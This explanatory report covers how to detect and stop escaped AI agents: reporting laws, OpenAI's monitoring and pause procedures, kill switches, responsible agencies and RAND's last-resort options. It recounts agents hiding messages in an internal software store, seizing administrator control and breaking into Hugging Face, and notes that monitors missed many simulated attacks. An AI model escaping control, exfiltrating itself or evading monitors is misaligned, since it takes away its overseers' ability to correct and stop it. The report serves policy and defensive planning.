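Investigators can't call anyone until they know an agent has escaped. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The act's code of practice gives them five days to report a serious security breach, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California law generally counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt.

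These laws cover developers of advanced models. They don't require a hosting company to report a suspicious customer, or a hobbyist to report an agent that has stopped obeying. Such an agent may be much easier to stop on the first day, when the hobbyist still remembers which accounts it has.

A wider duty to report would bring many false alarms, and people may stay silent if a report could lead to a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Some protection for people who report within a day would encourage them to come forward, but it shouldn't excuse them for recklessly launching the agent. The report could list just the agent's wallet addresses, accounts, model and last known host.

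### Shutdown procedures at AI developers

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced a system that checks a model's internal activity as it produces each token and passes anything worrying to slower, more thorough AI investigators (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

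People still make the decision. When OpenAI published its technical report, it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" as a goal, so OpenAI may not have them yet.

Pausing the activity within an hour of detecting a problem would be a great improvement on July. It might interrupt an agent copying a large model over a slow connection, but an agent that needs only a few passwords and a small program could send them out in seconds.

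OpenAI believes that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but earlier warnings didn't lead to a shutdown. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported unusual activity, and investigators traced it to agents using an internal software store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline and rebuilt it, but tests resumed two days later, and agents were back on the internet the day after that. Faster alerts would help only if staff also knew when they had to stop a test. OpenAI is now writing rules for this, including who has the authority to pause or end an activity.

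OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing being monitored, and the company also paused some of its training for two weeks. Cleaning up afterwards also costs money. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Monitors also miss things. Anthropic tested the one it used for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. According to Axios, half of the attacks got past the monitor all ten times, and it caught only eight every time. The evaluation organisation METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

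These procedures are mostly voluntary, and they work only while an agent is using the developer's systems. Companies that use agents can buy similar controls. Salesforce's MuleSoft, for example, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. But an agent that has escaped with an open-weight model and its own wallet doesn't need those credentials.

An off switch built into AI chips could stop such an agent. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed chips that stop working without a valid licence. Barnett and colleagues give hardware controls on computing their lowest readiness rating, meaning that no working prototype exists. They argue that this kind of technology has to exist before anyone needs it. Even if manufacturers started adding the switch now, millions of chips already in use would lack it.

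### Who would be in charge

No agency in the US, the EU or the UK appears to have a specific duty to stop a self-funding agent. Several would have part of the job:

| | Criminal investigation | Technical help for victims | Oversight of AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The FBI | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | No single federal regulator; some states have their own laws |
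| European Union | National police and prosecutors, with Europol and Eurojust coordinating | National cyber incident teams | The European Commission's AI Office, for general-purpose models |
| United Kingdom | The National Crime Agency and police forces | The National Cyber Security Centre | No dedicated regulator; the AI Security Institute tests models but can't order a shutdown |

If an agent has clearly committed a crime, the police would probably lead. But if it earns money legally and ignores its owner's commands, the police may have nothing to investigate, and the AI Office oversees the company that made its model, not the person who launched it. Nobody seems to be responsible for warning every likely host, either, or for watching for stored copies after the case is closed.

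In the RAND exercise on a rogue AI attack, Smith and colleagues asked a simulated meeting of the president's top advisers who was responsible. A small agent would never get that much attention. Governments could solve much of this problem cheaply by naming one agency to receive the first report and giving it the power to pass the case on. In the EU, that agency would still need a counterpart in each member state, because Europol can't seize servers itself.

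### The last resorts RAND examined

RAND has also considered what the United States could do about a vastly more dangerous AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the country might be able to take quickly on its own and that could work worldwide.

The first was to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

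150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

Even then, the pulse might not destroy the right computers. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the strength of the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse would probably do more damage to the power grid. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and respond with their own weapons.

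Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably impossible to do completely. Vermeer considered three ways to try:

- The largest networks could stop announcing the routes that traffic takes between them. The US government would need control of nearly all of these networks at once, and many are outside the country.
- The 12 organisations that run the internet's root name servers could switch them off. Nine are American. Most website names would stop working after about a day, but an AI could use numerical addresses instead.
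- Workers could disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of these, as well as over 600 undersea cables in use or planned, and traffic could still travel through private links and satellites.

Any of these would at best contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would spread across computers and use up the processing power it needed, while others would find and delete it. Defenders could run the latter on whole data centres, which might give them an advantage over an AI that had to steal its computing power. But a program with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might also be hard to control. Vermeer considers this option more likely to work than the other two, though still highly speculative.

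Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is reliable and that governments should plan together before a crisis, so that many countries can act locally at the same time. Most of the harm from the first two would fall on people who had nothing to do with the AI, and both would be far too drastic for an agent that rents a few servers. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Even that would usually be more than is needed to stop such an agent if its hosting provider responded when contacted.
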